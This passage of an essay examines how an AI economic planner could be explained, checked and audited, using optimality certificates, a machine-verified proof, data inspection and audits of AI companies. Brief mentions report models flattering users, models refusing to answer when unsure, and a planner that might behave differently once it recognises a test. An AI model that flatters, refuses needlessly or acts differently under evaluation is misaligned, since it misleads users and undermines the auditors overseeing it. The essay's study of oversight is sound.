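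Mishra and colleagues also showed some people two separate assessments, one from the car's photographs and one from its specifications. When the two agreed, people rejected only 25.0% of the wrong advice, compared with 37.5% when they saw just the combined verdict. Yet the adviser was no more accurate when the assessments agreed, and both came from the same model. If a ministry showed its planner's economic and environmental assessments side by side, people might likewise trust the plan more than they should when the two agreed.

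In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations made people rely more on an AI's predictions without making their decisions more accurate. People who saw only the predictions could already tell right ones from wrong ones fairly well, and adding explanations increased reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones. Expertise may not prevent this. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) describes a study of 457 clinicians who diagnosed acute respiratory failure. A biased AI with explanations lowered their accuracy by 9.1 percentage points, and the explanations didn't help them recognise the bias.

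The most encouraging results come from *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022), in which 731 people tried to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. Explanations made no difference to how often people accepted wrong answers in easy mazes. In hard mazes, people who got explanations accepted fewer wrong answers, because using the explanation took much less effort than solving the maze. People also accepted fewer when the explanation was easier to follow and when they earned more for being right.

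This fits the other experiments reasonably well. Reading an AI's argument that a car is fairly priced takes about as much effort as judging the car, and the argument adds no new evidence. For the glass factory, the useful part of an explanation is therefore probably the energy figure, which a worker can check in a minute, not the account of how shadow prices work. It would also help to flag anything unusual, such as a proposal to close a factory that met every target last year.

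But all these tasks have a right answer, and none of the experiments measured whether an explanation helps people argue that a plan has the wrong goal.

### Why those who govern might owe an explanation

A planning ministry could use these findings to argue that it should explain less and let the public judge its plans by their outcomes. The philosopher Alex John London made a similar argument about medical AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades without knowing how it worked, because they could see that it was effective. If a planner reliably keeps shops stocked and hospitals staffed, asking for an explanation of its plans may seem unnecessary.

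The argument is strong where people agree on what counts as success. Nobody needs to know how a network forecasts flour sales if its forecasts stay accurate. The argument is much weaker for the factory, because the glassworkers and the rest of the country want different things from the plan, whereas patients who take aspirin all want less pain. A high score on the planner's own objective doesn't show that the objective was fair. Nor do good results show that the planner made its decisions for good reasons. If it closed only inefficient factories, but spared the inefficient ones in towns that had voted for the government, it could still produce excellent totals.

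In *The Right to Explanation* (2022), Kate Vredenburgh argues that people need explanations for informed self-advocacy, the ability to represent their own interests to an institution that has power over their lives. They need to know the rules in advance so that they can plan around them, and to know afterwards how the institution applied the rules so that they can contest mistakes. A glassworker who knows that energy use decides which factories stay open can press for a new furnace, but she can do little if she knows only that the network has an excellent record.

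Seth Lazar argues in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2024) that people who use computer systems to govern owe explanations to the whole political community, not just to those a decision affects. Citizens authorise officials' power, so they have to be able to judge whether officials use it for proper purposes and within their authority. On this view, a teacher who lives far from the glass factory and will never buy its windows also has a claim to know why it closed.

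Citizens mainly need to know the purpose of a decision, the rule behind it, the facts that mattered and who approved the rule, and neither argument requires anyone to explain every neuron. An explicit planner can supply all of this information about a decision, while a learned one can supply only part of it. A reasonable compromise would be to let networks make forecasts, such as how much glass builders will need, and to leave the choice between factories to an explicit planner. People might not understand the reasons for a forecast, but they could later compare it with what builders bought. This arrangement could perform somewhat worse than a network that made the whole decision.

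### The legal right to explanation in the EU

European Union law already gives people a narrow right to an explanation. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, people can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a fully automated decision based on their personal data significantly affects them. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice clarified what this means in the case of an Austrian woman whom a mobile phone company had refused a contract after an automated credit check. The court held that the credit-rating firm had to explain, in a way she could understand, which of her data it had used and how, and that a complex formula would not be enough. The firm might do so by telling her how far different data would have changed the result, much as the glassworkers could learn how much energy they would have to save.

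The EU's AI Act adds a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. People have this right if they believe that a decision with legal or similarly significant effects has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right covers only certain high-risk uses, including credit, public benefits and the management of workers, and excludes critical infrastructure such as electricity supply. The Act set a starting date of August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, which could delay the right's practical effect.

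Lawmakers didn't design either right for a planned economy. If an AI system chose which glassworkers to dismiss, a dismissed worker could ask why it chose her over a colleague. She would have a much weaker claim to know why the factory closed, because that decision might not have used any data about her, and the AI Act's list of high-risk uses doesn't include production planning.

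## Checking a plan without following how it was made

Workers who can't find out why a planner closed their factory may still be able to check whether the plan is good, because checking an answer can be far easier than producing it. A hard sudoku may take an hour to solve, but a child who doesn't know who solved it or how can confirm in a minute that every row, column and box of the finished grid contains each digit once.

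### Proving that no plan does better

Anyone in the town that makes food and flats can check the plan to produce 40 tonnes of food and 30 flats. It takes 40 + 2 × 30 = 100 units of labour and 3 × 40 + 30 = 150 units of energy, which is exactly what the town has, and it scores 70. The plan is therefore workable, but this check doesn't rule out another plan that scores 75.

The shadow prices, 0.4 for labour and 0.2 for energy, rule that out. At those prices, a tonne of food uses resources worth 0.4 + 3 × 0.2 = 1, and a flat uses resources worth 2 × 0.4 + 0.2 = 1. Each adds one point to the score, so every point requires resources worth 1. The town's labour and energy are worth 100 × 0.4 + 150 × 0.2 = 70 in total, so no plan can score more than 70. The two prices form an optimality certificate, a short set of numbers that proves a plan is the best for the stated goals and data.

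Mathematicians call the rule behind this duality. Choose a price p, zero or higher, for each of the m resources, so that no good is worth more than the resources it uses:

b₁ⱼp₁ + b₂ⱼp₂ + … + bₘⱼpₘ ≥ wⱼ for every good j

Then every workable plan satisfies

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ ≤ r₁p₁ + r₂p₂ + … + rₘpₘ

The left side is the plan's score and the right side is the value of all the economy's resources. The score can't exceed the value of the resources the plan uses, and the plan can't use more than the economy has. Whenever a linear programme has a best plan, some set of prices makes the two sides equal. Every best plan therefore has a certificate, and standard software calculates it along with the plan.

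Operators can't fake a certificate by inventing prices. To pass off a plan worth 45 as the best, they might announce prices of 0.3 for labour and 0.1 for energy. A resident would then find that a tonne of food uses resources worth only 0.6, less than the 1 it adds to the score, and would reject the certificate. Imperfect prices can still be useful. Prices of 0.5 and 0.2 pass the test for both goods and show that no plan can score above 80, which proves that a plan worth 70 is at most 10 points short of the best.

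The check takes fairly little computation even for very large plans. The largest problem that Deza and colleagues solved had about 40 billion entries in its table. A checker would multiply each entry once for the limits and once for the prices, about 80 billion multiplications in all, which one ordinary processor could do in a few minutes after loading the data. Few citizens would do this themselves, but a trade union, a university and an opposition party could each run the check and would all get the same answer.

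All-or-nothing decisions are harder to certify. The town deciding whether to build a brickworks needs two certificates, one proving that no plan with the brickworks scores more than 58 and another proving that no plan without it scores more than 50. Each further such decision can double the number of cases. Software can often rule out many cases at once, but the full proof may still be enormous, so the town might have to accept proof that its plan is within 2% of the best.

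A learned planner's output can go through the same check if somebody else calculates the prices, but finding exact prices takes about as much work as solving the planning problem by ordinary methods.

### Perfect certificates for bad plans

The certificate depends on the table of recipes. Suppose the builders falsely report that a flat takes 2 units of energy instead of 1.

| | True figures | False figures |
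|---|---:|---:|
| Energy per flat in the table | 1 | 2 |
| Food (tonnes) | 40 | 25 |
| Flats | 30 | 37.5 |
| Shadow price of labour | 0.4 | 0.25 |
| Shadow price of energy | 0.2 | 0.25 |
| Certified best score | 70 | 62.5 |
| Energy the plan really needs | 150 | 112.5 |

The false plan passes every test a resident could run on paper. With labour and energy each priced at 0.25 a unit, a tonne of food and a flat both use resources worth 1, and the town's resources are worth 100 × 0.25 + 150 × 0.25 = 62.5. Yet the town gets 15 tonnes less food than it would under a truthful plan and leaves 37.5 units of energy unused. The builders gain from the lie because the plan gives them 75 units of labour instead of 60 and twice the energy they need.

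Someone who read the town's electricity meter might notice the leftover energy. But if the builders sold it privately, the meter would show the 150 units predicted in the plan.

A certificate doesn't protect against a bad goal either. The plan of 50 flats and no food, which was best when a tonne of food counted 0.49, has a valid certificate even though it leaves the town with nothing to eat. At prices of 0.5 for labour and zero for energy, a tonne of food uses resources worth 0.5 and adds only 0.49 to the score.

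### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Mathematicians faced a similar division of labour in November 2026. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are spread along the number line. He had found the proof with Claude, the company's AI model. A printed version would be too long for any human to check, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, so he published about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a proof assistant introduced in 2013. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) explains that Lean reduces the need for repeated checking by hand.

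Alpöge and Claude had worked on the proof for about six weeks. One independent checking program accepted it in about 28 minutes and another in just over three, according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026). Within a day, the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, had certified the proof as correct.

The checkers might have contained errors, so the communities used several. Hindustan Times notes that a bug in one is unlikely to turn up in another written by different people in a different programming language. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) adds that two of the checkers came with formal proofs that they could not accept a wrong proof. The communities also ran the tests on an inert copy, so malicious code hidden in the original files could not interfere.

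But a clean run doesn't show that the code proves the right statement. According to HeadTopics, the author could have stated the hypothesis wrongly, or assumed somewhere in the 17 million lines what the code was meant to prove. Checkers therefore used two separate tools to compare the statement with the definition already in Mathlib, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, confirmed that the main results relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. The comparison was convincing partly because people with no stake in the proof had written the definition before the proof existed. A year earlier, Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had reported adding a formal statement of the hypothesis to Mathlib in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*.

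A town could copy that order of events. Before the planner ran, the town would publish its goals, its limits and the meaning of every entry in its table, all written by people who did not work for the planner. Afterwards, anyone could compare the published problem with the one the planner solved. A ministry that quietly changed the weight on food would have to explain the mismatch.

The parallel with mathematics has limits. Mathematicians settled long ago what the Riemann hypothesis means, and that won't change. An economic plan depends on millions of measurements that go out of date, and there is no established correct amount of energy for a flat.

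A correct proof doesn't give people understanding either. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge admitted he was presenting a complete argument before he had mastered the mathematics around it, and that researchers are now trying to turn the code into shorter explanations that specialists can follow. In September 2026, two months before the proof, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, had declared that solving famous problems is only a proxy for the real aim of understanding them. The gap between proof and understanding matters in planning too. Residents who know that 70 is the highest possible score know that they can't have more of everything, but they don't know what they would have to give up for ten more flats, or whether the score measures anything they care about.

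### Inspecting the data

The arithmetic can be flawless while the table is wrong, so inspectors have to check the table against actual conditions. They can visit a random sample of building sites instead of every one. If 5% of a million reports are false, a sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one false report. But if only one report in a thousand is false, inspectors need about 3,000 visits for the same chance.

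Shadow prices can help inspectors decide where to look. Energy has a shadow price of 0.2 and the town builds 30 flats, so an error of one unit of energy per flat should lose the town about 0.2 × 30 = 6 points. The actual loss is 7.5. The estimate is rough, but inspectors using it would check the flats before a good that the town makes twice a year. They can also check claims against records from the other side of a transaction, such as the power station's records of how much energy it delivered to the builders.

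Inspectors may need legal force to get the records. Suresh Naidu's *The Evidence-based Policy Path to Socialism* describes how New York City set a minimum wage for food delivery workers, using subpoenaed data from the delivery apps to estimate what wage was feasible. The apps then changed how they scheduled workers so that fewer sat idle while logged on. The city had good data on how the apps behaved before the rule, but the rule changed their behaviour. A planner's table can go wrong in the same way, even if every entry was true when it was collected.

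### Rival experts and rival planners

With certificates, a rival expert who thinks the official plan is wasteful can show the public by producing one plan that stays within the published limits and scores higher. She doesn't need to explain what went wrong inside the planner. Anyone can check both conditions, which makes this a much fairer contest than a debate between two economists.

The contest works only if both sides accept the same table. Suppose the critic knows that each flat takes 1 unit of energy, not the official 2, and submits the plan of 40 tonnes and 30 flats. By the official figures, her plan needs 3 × 40 + 2 × 30 = 180 units of energy, so the town's checker will reject it as impossible. She first has to persuade others that the official figure is wrong, and for that she needs access to the building sites. Rival experts therefore need inspection rights as well as computers.

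OpenAI and Anthropic have already tried acting as each other's critics. In August 2025, they tested each other's models and published the results, as Mezha's *OpenAI та Anthropic провели взаємну оцінку безпеки своїх моделей ШІ* reports. Anthropic raised concerns about OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and found that most of the models it tested tended to flatter users. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models often refused to answer when they might be wrong. Rivals have good reason to look for faults, and relations were poor enough that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to its tools earlier that month. But the tests left out OpenAI's newest model, GPT-5, and two competitors also share an interest in not finding a fault that would get both regulated.

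Two AI planners from different organisations could check each other in the same way. If they produced different plans from the same goals and data, the certificates would show which plan was better. The public would learn little about whether the data were accurate if the planners agreed, since both would have used the builders' false figure.

Using AI to examine AI can also add errors. Three researchers, two of them from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated OpenAI after a security incident in July 2026. They spent a total of six days on site and had so much material that they gave most of the analysis to AI agents. One of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' results were often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

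### Trying a policy in public

A trial can expose mistakes that everyone with access to the table has missed, because it measures what happens when people live under a policy. To test the proposal to send hospital patients home after two days instead of five, a planner could pick 20 of 40 hospitals by lot to try it for six months, while the others kept patients for five days. Researchers who asked relatives how much care they gave would find the unpaid work that the plan had left out, without having to settle any argument about economic method.

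Naidu wants a democracy to run such experiments all the time, as Amazon and Uber do, but to publish the results. In most social experiments, he argues, officials learn from the results, and the subjects are poor people or prisoners who have little say. If the subjects also learned from the results, he suggests, they could use them in their own debates, and well-run experiments can persuade sceptics over time. His example is a minimum wage that rises when demand for deliveries is high. A city can't work out the right formula from past records, because demand depended on the prices the apps were charging. It would have to vary the terms and observe what happens.

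The constant experiments he proposes would interfere with people's lives, and he says they would be extremely oppressive without democratic legitimacy. Besides voting, people would have to accept being in the control group. A family whose father came home from hospital after two days, while a neighbour's father stayed for five, would have good reason to object if the planner had picked the hospitals, but might accept the difference if a lottery had decided and they had helped to choose what the trial measured.

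Naidu also mentions Megan Stevenson, who writes about criminology and argues that small interventions seldom change much because so many other forces counteract them. If she is right, many trials of small policies will find little effect. Large policies are hard to test for other reasons. If half the districts build more flats, they take cement and electricians from the other half, so the comparison makes the policy look better than it would be nationwide. A government also can't test a national railway by building it in a randomly chosen half of the country. Trials suit discharge rules, school hours and wage formulas, which a government can apply in some places and later reverse.

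### How audits have worked so far

An audit is an examination of a system, its data or its results by someone who does not run it. New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, requires audits of certain automated tools that employers use for hiring or promotion. It was the first law in the world to make companies carry out and publish bias audits of commercial algorithms, according to *Null Compliance* (2024). The audit must examine whether the tool disadvantages people by race or gender. It does not have to cover anything else, so a tool that rejected everyone over 50 could pass.

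By early November 2024, Gerchick and colleagues (2025) had found only 44 public reports, covering 116 audits. About 2% of Fortune 500 companies had an audit they could find. Some of the others may have had no duty to publish, but outsiders can't tell which. The law gives employers wide discretion to decide whether it covers them. PYMNTS's *Cornell University Finds Few Companies Disclosing AI Influence on Hiring* reports that some employers say their tools don't count because a human makes the decision. Many employers also don't record applicants' race and gender, which the audit needs.

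The city's enforcement was weak as well. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called it "ineffective" in December 2025. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the city's consumer department had found one problem among 32 companies, while the Comptroller's team found 17 possible violations. The department had particular trouble when employers disclosed nothing, according to a statement from the Comptroller reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025). The department relied largely on complaints, which applicants can't make if they don't know that software rejected them.

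To avoid that circle, an audit law for an AI planner should name the systems it covers instead of letting their operators decide, and inspectors should start work without waiting for a complaint. Citizens are even less likely to complain about a plan than about a job application, because the harm from a bad plan is mostly goods that nobody made.

In 2026, METR assessed Anthropic in much more depth, examining how fast the company's models were improving and how much of the speed-up came from AI doing research. Over about 11 weeks, it studied internal test scores, records of computing power and staff surveys, and held about 15 interviews. It estimated that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be closer to 1.3 or 3 times. It also judged that Anthropic's public risk report from August had understated the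 acceleration, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Before it was published in November, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to TheZvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic could redact anything, and METR could disclose only that material had been redacted, what access METR had been given, and whether a finding depended on the missing material. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and might help other companies speed up.

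His reasons may be good, but outsiders can't judge them without seeing what he removed. METR said that the public had to rely on its judgment more than it considered ideal. A redacted audit convinces only people who already trust the auditor, unlike an optimality certificate, which anyone who can multiply can check. The audit therefore leaves the public relying on METR instead of the company. That is still an improvement, since METR has less reason than Anthropic to present the company favourably. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier risk report from the company for not adequately supporting its conclusion.

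A planning ministry that also has secrets could show the unredacted audit to a second group that the auditor didn't choose, perhaps a parliamentary committee with members from every party. Similarly, TheZvi thinks Congress should subpoena METR's report.

Auditors also need to keep some information secret. Factory managers who know which sites inspectors will visit can prepare those sites, and a company that sees the test questions can train its AI to pass. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) therefore argues for protecting the privacy of both auditors and those they audit, and explores cryptography and special hardware as ways to do it.

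Even with complete access, an auditor may not be able to predict how a system will behave later. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of human control over AI, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to learn much from a test about settings outside the test. An audit of a planner in a year of good harvests might reveal little about how it would ration food in a bad one. Auditors could ask it to plan for invented droughts and fuel crises, but a planner that can recognise a test might behave differently during one.

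### Who chooses, pays and checks the auditors

On 29 September 2026, six companies signed an AI safety accord with President Trump. They promised internal controls, an internal team to monitor them, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee the rest. The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding", according to Maggie Eastland's *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*. In December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

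Under this arrangement, each company picks its own auditor. The auditor reports to a committee of the company's board, according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). That may help directors who want to know what their engineers are doing, but it does much less for the public. To serve the public, a planner's auditors would have to report to parliament and publish as much as they could.

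A chosen auditor's independence depends on its contract. In early October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators inside their offices could publish, according to people who spoke to Reuters for *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over full reports. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that on 15 October, Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and access like that of its own risk staff. They can publish without approval, apart from limited redactions.

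METR can also state publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. So far it is the only evaluator on these terms, and evaluators on the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers still need permission to publish, according to UA.News' *Anthropic предоставила METR доступ уровня сотрудников*. OpenAI's terms look stricter. It announced four outside assessors in November, but in many cases it can approve their team members and choose which staff they interview, according to Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI.

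Money is another source of influence. METR is funded by donations, takes no payment from AI companies and refuses gifts from employees of the leading ones. But it uses large amounts of free access to their models, which a company could withdraw if it took offence. If every ministry and large factory needed an auditor, donations could support only a few of them. A levy on all planned industries could fund them instead, at a rate that no audited body could cut.

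Letting the government choose the auditors wouldn't make them neutral. Eastland writes that Trump's officials had distrusted several evaluators because of their ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good by calculation and whose supporters often favour slower AI development. In a planned economy, the government might also own the planner, and would prefer auditors who liked its plans. A lottery among qualified firms would take the choice away from the government, but auditors replaced every year might leave just as they began to understand the system. METR's view of what might slow Anthropic down, for example, changed several times as it received more detail. Replacing a third of the auditors each year would be a reasonable compromise.

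Somebody also has to check the auditors, and New York's experience suggests that a small sample can be enough. The State Comptroller's team reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations where the city's inspectors had found one, which exposed how poorly the inspectors were checking. The mayor couldn't stop the review because the Comptroller is a state official whom voters elect separately. A planner's auditors could face the same test if another elected body repeated a small random share of their inspections each year and published the differences.

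Auditors also rely on insiders, who can tell them which file to ask for. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). One of the two wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Anyone who loses a job at OpenAI can at least look for work at a rival company, but an engineer who reported a false figure in a national plan might find that the planner ran every other employer in the field.

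## Who controls the computers, the data and production

An engineer with nowhere else to work has a strong reason to keep quiet. Whoever owns the computers, data and factories behind a plan can also weaken oversight in less obvious ways. The owner decides what outsiders may see, as Anthropic did when it redacted METR's audit. The owner employs most of the people who understand the system, so a reviewer who criticises it may be criticising her next employer. The owner also sets the planning software's defaults. If the software leaves out care given by relatives until somebody applies to include it, families have to campaign to have that care counted, even though the software counts the hospital's work automatically.

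An owner can also threaten to leave. Suppose a region's planner runs on a private company's machines, and moving it to another supplier would cost the region €100 million. The company can refuse any change worth less than that to the public, because the region would lose more by switching than by giving in. The company may never have to make the threat openly. The political scientist Charles Lindblom argued in *The Market as Prison* (1982) that businesses punish unwelcome policies automatically, because they invest less when they expect lower profits, which eliminates jobs and leads voters to blame the government. A state that owned the machines would not take them abroad, but its officials could still cut the budget of a troublesome inspector.

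### Who owns AI computing power

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to the research group Epoch AI. The group's *Who owns the world's compute?* estimates that Google alone held about a quarter of the AI computing power sold since 2022. These estimates are based on chip sales and miss some owners.

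Computing power is just as concentrated geographically. Since 2022, 72% of AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. That leaves less than a fifth for everyone else, so most countries that wanted a large AI planner would have to run it on foreign machines or buy many more of their own. Catching up would be expensive. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta spent more than $1.1 trillion on AI infrastructure between 2023 and June 2026 and planned to spend $745 billion in 2026 alone, according to The Insider's *Google, Amazon, Microsoft и Meta с 2023 года вложили в ИИ-инфраструктуру*, which cites the *Financial Times*.

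Some of the companies that make the leading models own few of the computers they use. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic, whose Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record on Epoch's index of AI capabilities by November 2026, has relied mainly on Google and Amazon for computing power, and OpenAI on Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 10% to 15% of the world's supply at the end of 2025, and that the best-resourced developers together probably used less than half. A government that took over a leading AI developer might therefore acquire mostly contracts to rent computers, and few computers.

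It is also harder to keep exclusive control of models than of computers. Anyone can download an open-weight model, because its developer has published its internal numbers. In a test that Bogaart and colleagues describe, one of these models, GLM 5.3, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. A model that can do this could probably also help a trade union look for mistakes in an economic plan.

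The concentration of computing power matters more for some kinds of planner than for others. Deza and colleagues needed only 76 graphics processors for their largest problem, and a university could rent that many. An explicit planner may therefore need no more computing power than many public bodies could afford. A learned planner trained on a whole economy's records could need far more. Even a government with plenty of computers would still lack the table of recipes, which firms hold, and materials such as cement.

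### The means of prediction

In *The Means of Prediction and the Production Function of AI*, the Oxford economist Kasy (2026) calls computing power, data, expertise and energy the means of prediction. He starts from the textbook definition of AI as a system that maximizes a measurable objective. Kasy thinks most controversies arise because people disagree about the objective itself, not because systems miss it, as critics often complain. For example, software that screens out job applicants who might join a union may work exactly as the employer intended. Since nobody can build the system without these four inputs, whoever controls them chooses its objective.

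Kasy uses the mathematics of training to explain why so few organisations control the inputs. He cites a formula from researchers at Google DeepMind for a language model's average prediction error:

error = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28

N is the number of adjustable values in the model, D is the amount of training text, and E, A and B are constants. Larger models and more text reduce the error, but with diminishing returns. Halving the error from limited model size takes a model nearly 8 times as large, and halving the error from limited data takes about 12 times as much text. Kasy argues that this pattern started a race to build on a vast scale, which universities and other non-commercial groups couldn't afford to join.

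Under the same formula, a model an eighth of the size has only about twice as much of the error that comes from limited size. That might be good enough for a public body to check a plan, though not to compete with the company that made the plan.

Kasy argues that giving each person control over her own data wouldn't solve the problem, because a system learns patterns that apply to people who never shared anything. A health insurer could learn from volunteers which publicly visible traits predict a disease, then refuse cover to everyone with those traits. Even a strong protection such as differential privacy, which adds randomness so that nobody can tell whether a particular person's record is in the data, still lets the insurer learn the pattern. Similarly, a planner could learn how families heat their homes from the 90% who share their records, and use that to set fuel quotas for the 10%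 who refuse.

Kasy concludes that the people affected by a system should jointly control its objective. He suggests panels chosen by lot, or liquid democracy, in which people can vote on an issue themselves or lend their vote to someone they trust.

His claim that the holder of the inputs sets the objective seems right when nobody intervenes. The Texas electricity companies owned the power stations, kept the customer records and employed the engineers, yet the state made them take customers' priorities into account. It helped that a power station can't move to another state and that anyone can see whether a company has built a wind farm. A regulator would find it harder to see what score a company had trained its neural network to raise.

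### Why AI may pull control towards the centre

If AI makes central control more productive, breaking up ownership will sacrifice more output. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) uses a model to argue that AI is likely to make central control more productive, because it weakens the obstacle Hayek described, the difficulty of gathering knowledge that is dispersed among many people.

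The model has a headquarters and two managers, who might run cafés in the same chain. First they agree who will own the cafés. Then each of them puts in effort that no contract can spell out, such as learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat. Finally they divide the proceeds, and each person's share depends on what she adds to the groups that could form. A manager who owns her café can bargain for more, because she could run it alone if talks with headquarters broke down. This gives her a reason to make the effort.

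Suppose an extra hour of a manager's effort adds €12 when she and headquarters run only her café. Alone, she could earn a fraction α of that. If headquarters directs both cafés together, her effort is worth λ times as much. The Shapley value, a rule for dividing the proceeds, gives a weight of one sixth to what she adds alongside headquarters and one half to what she adds alone. The remaining third goes to what she adds when both managers and headquarters cooperate. That amount is the same whoever owns the cafés, so it doesn't affect the comparison.

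If α is a quarter and she owns her café, the hour earns her 12/6 + 3/2 = €3.50. If headquarters owns both cafés, she has nothing to run alone, and the hour earns her λ × 12/6. She therefore has a stronger incentive under headquarters' ownership once λ passes 1.75. The general condition is:

λ > 1 + 3α

Headquarters' own incentive to invest is never weaker when it owns the cafés, so central ownership produces more in total whenever this condition holds.

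Hayek's argument corresponds to the case where the managers can't pass on what they know. Even if headquarters owns both cafés, when it works with only one manager it can't use the other café, because nobody present knows how to run it. The gain from coordination disappears, and the manager earns 12/6 = €2 for her hour, whatever the value of λ. It is then always better for the managers to own the cafés. AI changes this by turning what they know into data that headquarters can copy, such as sales records that show which customers like peppermint ice cream. The condition above then applies again.

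Central ownership also requires somebody to process all that data. If there are N cafés and headquarters can keep track of only K of them, the condition becomes:

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

With 100 cafés and α still a quarter, central ownership is the better choice if λ exceeds about 6.3 when headquarters can follow 20 cafés, but λ only has to exceed about 1.26 when it can follow all 100. AI can therefore make central ownership the better choice by raising K, the number of cafés headquarters can follow, even if nothing about the cafés has changed.

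In the model, the two managers can't work together without headquarters. This assumption matters a great deal for forms of ownership, because if the managers could pool their data and coordinate their own cafés, they might get much of the gain without giving up ownership. A federation of cooperatives would try to do this. "Better" means only that total output is higher. The model doesn't specify who receives that output, and the headquarters could be either a ministry or a company.

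Brynjolfsson and Hitzig give several reasons decisions might stay local. AI may handle rare situations badly because it has few examples of them. Signals take minutes to reach Mars, so a rover there needs to be controlled on board. Laws may require a human doctor or pilot, and people may simply want a human judge. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect most of these reasons to apply to a shrinking share of the economy as AI improves, though local decisions could keep an advantage in turbulent periods.

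They also offer some evidence from business. In the 1980s the American chain Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system at headquarters to tell its shops when to mix dough, what to bake and when to hand out free samples. Walmart linked its shops to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and central managers chose what each shop would stock. The four largest American retailers' share of the sector rose from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40% today. These examples fit the theory, but most of the change happened before modern AI, and mergers and weak competition policy could produce the same trend. If the theory is right, a public that wants many separate owners will have to accept somewhat lower output.

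### What a private owner leaves to the public

Anthropic's plan to sell shares to the public shows how far a company can separate ownership from control. Ordinary investors will get one vote per share, but their shares together will carry only 49.9% of the votes on general matters. The seven co-founders will hold the other 50.1% through a single special share, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. They decide by majority how to use it, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports, so four of them could outvote all the other owners.

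The founders don't fully control Anthropic. According to the company, a separate trust elects and removes a majority of the board, and the trustees hold no equity and are independent of management and investors. The trust can replace directors but can't dismiss the chief executive directly, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic is using an exemption from stock exchange rules to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the nominations and governance committee.

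Control by founders and trustees may be a good way to protect a company's mission from investors who want quick profits. It does little for public oversight, because citizens elect neither group. If a company controlled this way ran an AI planner, a citizen who disagreed with the planner's objective could use a different service, if one existed, or ask her representatives to pass a law.

Some critics think the second route is already closed, because wealth buys too much political influence. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite a 2014 study by the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, which found that American policy follows the wishes of economic elites and organised interests more closely than those of average citizens. They add that an AI company may have a further advantage if people get their news and answers from its models. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (Veitch, 2025) cites the European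 Commission adviser Paul Nemitz on another imbalance, which is that large companies move easily between countries while the agencies that police them are small and divided. Governments also buy these companies' systems, so they have their own reasons to keep the details secret.

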